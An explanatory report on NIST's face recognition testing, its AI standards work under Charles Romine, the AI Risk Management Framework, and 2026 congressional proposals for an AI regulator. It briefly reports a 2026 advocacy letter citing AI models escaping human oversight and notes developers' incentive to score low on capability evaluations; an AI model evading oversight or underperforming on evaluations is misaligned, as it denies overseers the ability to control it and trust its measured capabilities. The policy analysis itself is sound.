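The Security Industry Association told the committee in 2020 that there was no example of facial recognition contributing to a mistaken arrest in more than a decade of police use in the United States. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

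Nine is a minimum count of the arrests because it leaves out undocumented cases. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches police ran, and we can't tell from the count how many of the arrests resulted from the demographic differences that NIST measured.

Police investigators often work from a candidate list of fixed length. Grother and colleagues called differences in the algorithm's false positives "immaterial" in such searches, because the list is equally long for everyone. Even the best algorithms, whose demographic differences are undetectable, therefore offer little protection. The outcome depends on whether the investigator picks the wrong face, and then on whether anyone checks the match against other evidence, as police could have done with the footage in Woodruff's case.

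The software could still influence that choice. With a typical algorithm, an investigator who sees the scores would see higher ones in searches for Black women. Grother and colleagues thought this might affect people's judgment over time, but the evidence they cited was weak. A study of fingerprint examiners had found little sign that scores influenced them, although the order of the candidates did.

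Automated alerts are different because a false positive can send someone to confront a customer. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged repeat shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists reports that false matches led staff to confront customers, ban some from stores and search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators barred Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years, and noted that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Differences between stores in cameras and photo quality, and not only the algorithm, may explain part of that gap.

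## How did NIST extend measurement and voluntary standards to AI, and what was Romine's part?

While Romine was testifying about facial recognition in 2019, his laboratory was working on standards for AI more broadly. Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed on 11 February 2019, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to issue a plan, through NIST, for how federal agencies should help develop AI technical standards. NIST delivered the plan on 9 August, one day before the deadline.

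### The 2019 standards plan

NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) drew on 97 written comments and a workshop that more than 400 people attended in person or online. It identified nine areas for standards: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interactions, metrics, networking, performance testing and reporting, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. Some standards, often written for older technologies, already existed in every area except trustworthiness, which covered properties such as accuracy, reliability, safety, security and explainability.

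NIST made four recommendations. It said agencies should coordinate their standards work under a designated coordinator and train staff for it. They should also fund research on how to build trustworthiness into standards, work with companies and universities on benchmarks, data and test facilities, and promote American priorities in international standards bodies. An agency that needed a standard was to look for an existing one first. If none was suitable, it could help write one, in a role ranging from following a committee's work to leading it.

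Private bodies would still write most of the standards. NIST repeated the legal and economic reasons that Romine gave Congress, and added that this suited a market economy and was open to many contributors. It contrasted this approach with that of governments that use standards to favor their own industries. It also preferred standards that require a level of performance without prescribing the technology, because a premature standard could lock in a poor design.

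NIST warned that a late standard could fail too, because dominant companies might already have built the market around their own products. Those companies can also afford to send the most people to standards committees, which is a reason to be wary of private leadership. NIST advised agencies to favor committees that were open to everyone affected, including ethicists and other non-engineers, but it could not require private bodies to balance their membership.

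NIST reported broad agreement that standards should take ethics into account, but no clear idea of how to do so or whether the science was ready. Owners and users would decide which risks to accept, within the law. Romine had made a similar point to Congress about choosing a face recognition threshold.

### What Romine did and said

The plan lists Tabassi, Carnahan and colleagues (2019) as its authors, but not Romine. Elham Tabassi, who worked in Romine's laboratory and became its chief of staff, was the contact for public comments. According to NIST, she was later chosen as the government's AI standards coordinator, the position the plan had proposed. Romine ran the laboratory, served on the federal subcommittee for machine learning and AI, and explained the work in public.

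Romine (2019) listed five characteristics of trustworthy AI in *NIST AI Activities*, slides dated 4 June 2019, the day the Oversight Committee questioned him: accuracy, reliability, robustness, privacy and explainability. He described explainable AI as the basis for addressing fairness, bias, transparency, security and safety. That seems too strong, because NIST's own demographic study found large differences in error rates without examining how any of the algorithms worked. An explanation might still help a developer fix such differences.

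Romine gave a fuller account in a January 2020 interview, NIST's *Trustworthy AI*. He joked that 10 people in a room would produce 11 definitions of AI. He wanted AI systems to protect privacy, resist attacks or at least recognize them, and "fail gracefully" in conditions they weren't trained for. He said companies were good at bringing products to market but often hadn't thought hard about how to measure such properties. When people asked how an agency with a budget of $150 million could influence a multitrillion-dollar industry, he answered that it could do so only by working with industry, which trusted NIST.

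He also said that AI risks could be "pretty high if they're not managed ahead of time", but that for the foreseeable future the systems would be too fragile and dependent on people to take over. Later events have supported his warning more than his reassurance. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations cited recent incidents of AI models escaping human oversight (ARI, 2026). The models were less dependent on people than Romine had expected, although the incidents did not amount to a takeover.

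Romine also helped launch NIST's workshops on the subject. The draft agenda for NIST's *Exploring AI Trustworthiness* (2020) lists him for the opening session with the agency's director, Walter Copan. In January 2021 he welcomed participants to a three-day workshop on explainability, which 563 people attended.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress made part of this program a legal duty in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The act gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. Because the statute specified that the framework be voluntary, NIST could not have made it binding.

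Tabassi led the work in Romine's laboratory. She, not Romine, testified about it to a House Science subcommittee on 29 September 2022 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Trustworthy AI*, 2023). In her written testimony, she described herself as the lead for NIST's trustworthy and responsible AI program (Tabassi, 2022, in *Trustworthy AI*).

Romine had mentioned the draft only in passing in his opening statement to another Science subcommittee that June. But according to the House transcript, he explained an idea central to the framework. He told Representative Jay Obernolte that privacy risk comes from how an organization uses data and isn't inherent in the data. Face photos collected for one purpose can carry a completely different risk when used for another.

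NIST released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Fairness and safety, which Romine's 2019 slides had placed under explainability, were now listed separately. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics and warns that the characteristics can conflict. More detailed records make a system easier to audit, for example, but may expose personal information.

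The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a police department wants software that searches a mugshot database for a face from a surveillance camera.

*Govern* covers the policies, responsibilities and culture that the other functions depend on. The department would name the official responsible for the tool, train its investigators, and decide who can suspend its use. It might also prohibit arrests based only on a face match.

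*Map* means working out what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm. The department would notice that the vendor's best results came from mugshots, while its own pictures are blurred and taken from above. It would list the people at risk, including anyone in the database who resembles a suspect. It could also decide at this stage not to buy the software.

*Measure* means testing and monitoring those risks, with numbers where possible. The department would test its investigators and the exact version of the software it plans to buy on local camera images of people whose identities it knows. Some of the searches would be for people who aren't in the database. Suppose investigators wrongly pick someone in 3 percent of those searches. If the department expects to run 1,000 real searches a year for people who aren't in its database, it should expect to pick about 30 wrong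 people.

*Manage* means deciding what to do about the measured risks. The department could raise the threshold, shorten the candidate list, require independent evidence before an arrest, or abandon the project. After launch, it would log errors and repeat the tests whenever the vendor updated the software. If a system's risks are unacceptable, NIST advises organizations to stop developing or using it until they can manage those risks. But NIST doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so the department decides whether 30 wrong people a year is too many.

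### Measuring without a right answer

NIST can score face matching because it knows whether two photos show the same person. Several of the seven trustworthiness characteristics have no comparable correct answer to score against.

At a workshop NIST sponsored in March 2021, Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania explained that fairness has many numerical definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021) summarizes the workshop.

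Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and that 80 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. With a perfect predictor, the bank would approve exactly those people and make no errors in either group, but it would approve 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. To approve 60 from each group, it would have to reject 20 people who would repay and lend to 20 who would not. NIST could measure error rates and approval rates precisely, but those measurements would not determine which of the two the bank should equalize.

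Face recognition has this problem too, since Grother's team had to decide whether to use one threshold for everyone. But they could still check every match against a known identity.

Explainability is harder to define. Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research told the workshop that different people need different things from an explanation. One that helps an engineer find a fault might not help a rejected loan applicant. She suggested testing whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. Researchers could, for instance, give loan officers a set of decisions with known mistakes and count how many they catch with and without explanations. This would make usefulness measurable, but the result would apply only to that task and those users.

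Testers can prove that a model leaks private data by attacking it, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe. Ilya Mironov of Facebook described attacks that extracted names and addresses from the training data of GPT-2, an early language model. Differential privacy guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one person's data will hardly change the output. Kearns noted, however, that there was no empirical test to verify this guarantee. An auditor would therefore have to check the design and the code.

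A test can mislead even where right answers exist. Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google described models trained to spot serious skin lesions using pictures of patients who had already had surgery. The models relied heavily on the surgical scars. Testing them on more pictures from the same source would have made them look accurate, but the patients who most needed a diagnosis had no scars yet.

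Jeannette Wing of Columbia University concluded that many trust attributes may never have formal metrics, but that researchers should develop metrics for as many as they can. This seems right, and it fits the AI RMF, which allows qualitative as well as quantitative assessment. But qualitative assessments are harder to compare between companies. NIST could rank hundreds of face algorithms by false negative rate, but the framework provides no similar way to rank AI systems by trustworthiness.

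### Does voluntary guidance work?

The main argument for voluntary guidance is that AI has many different uses and changes quickly. One framework has to serve hospitals, banks and police departments, whose risks have little in common. David Palmer of the Federal Reserve Board told the 2021 workshop that detailed rules specific to AI would be difficult to write, and probably less useful because the technology changed so fast. Romine said in 2022 that NIST had kept its similar privacy framework independent of any particular regulation or technology so that organizations around the world could use it.

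The obvious objection to NIST's voluntary framework is that a careless company can ignore it. ARI and the other signatories of the September letter wrote that AI companies' voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They were criticizing the companies' promises, but the same objection applies to NIST's framework.

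Another weakness is that organizations that do follow the framework can largely judge their own work. Nico Economou of the company H5 said that when NIST tested software that searches documents for lawsuits, the people operating it typically thought it was more accurate than NIST found it to be.

There is little direct evidence on how well the framework works. Organizations don't have to tell NIST whether they use it, and a company could complete all the paperwork without making its system any safer. The framework has some legal effect in Texas, where an AI law that took effect in January 2026 can protect companies that substantially comply with NIST's companion guidance for generative AI or a comparable framework.

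Binding rules don't guarantee good practice either. At the June 2022 hearing, Candice Wright of the Government Accountability Office discussed a survey in which 13 of 14 agencies lacked complete information about which outside face recognition systems their employees used. Some had to poll their staff to find out. Federal law already called on agencies to assess the privacy effects of their systems, but Wright said they did so to varying extents. An agency that doesn't know which systems it uses can't complete the first steps of a risk assessment, whether mandatory or voluntary.

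### Revisions since 2025

The framework has also met political opposition. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), published after Romine had left, ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This affects some recommendations, such as one on workforce diversity, but not the four functions. Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight* reports that Senator Ted Cruz was still criticizing the framework in March 2026. He wanted NIST to concentrate on voluntary measurement standards and stay away from regulation.

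The Biden administration announced NIST's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The center works with developers through voluntary agreements, much as NIST's face recognition test depends on companies to submit their software. The action plan assigned the center to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, so NIST kept an important role in testing even as the Trump administration trimmed its general guidance.

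### Proposals for a regulator

In December 2026, Congress had three proposals before it that would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to oversee tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organizations for testing.

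The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

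The SAFE AI Act would let a center that grew out of NIST's measurement work impose limits itself instead of leaving them to policymakers, a very different role from the one Romine described to Congress. Developers could no longer decline testing, as Amazon had done with the face recognition test. They might also be less open with evaluators whose findings could stop a product, and Romine had considered industry's trust essential to NIST's influence. Placing evaluators inside the companies would make the government less dependent on that trust, provided the evaluators could see the relevant models and records.

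CAISI would also need something to measure. The draft would allow limits on either capability growth or the inputs used to build a model. Inputs such as computing power are fairly easy to count, but limiting capability growth would require an agreed scale of capability, and developers would have a strong incentive to score low on it.
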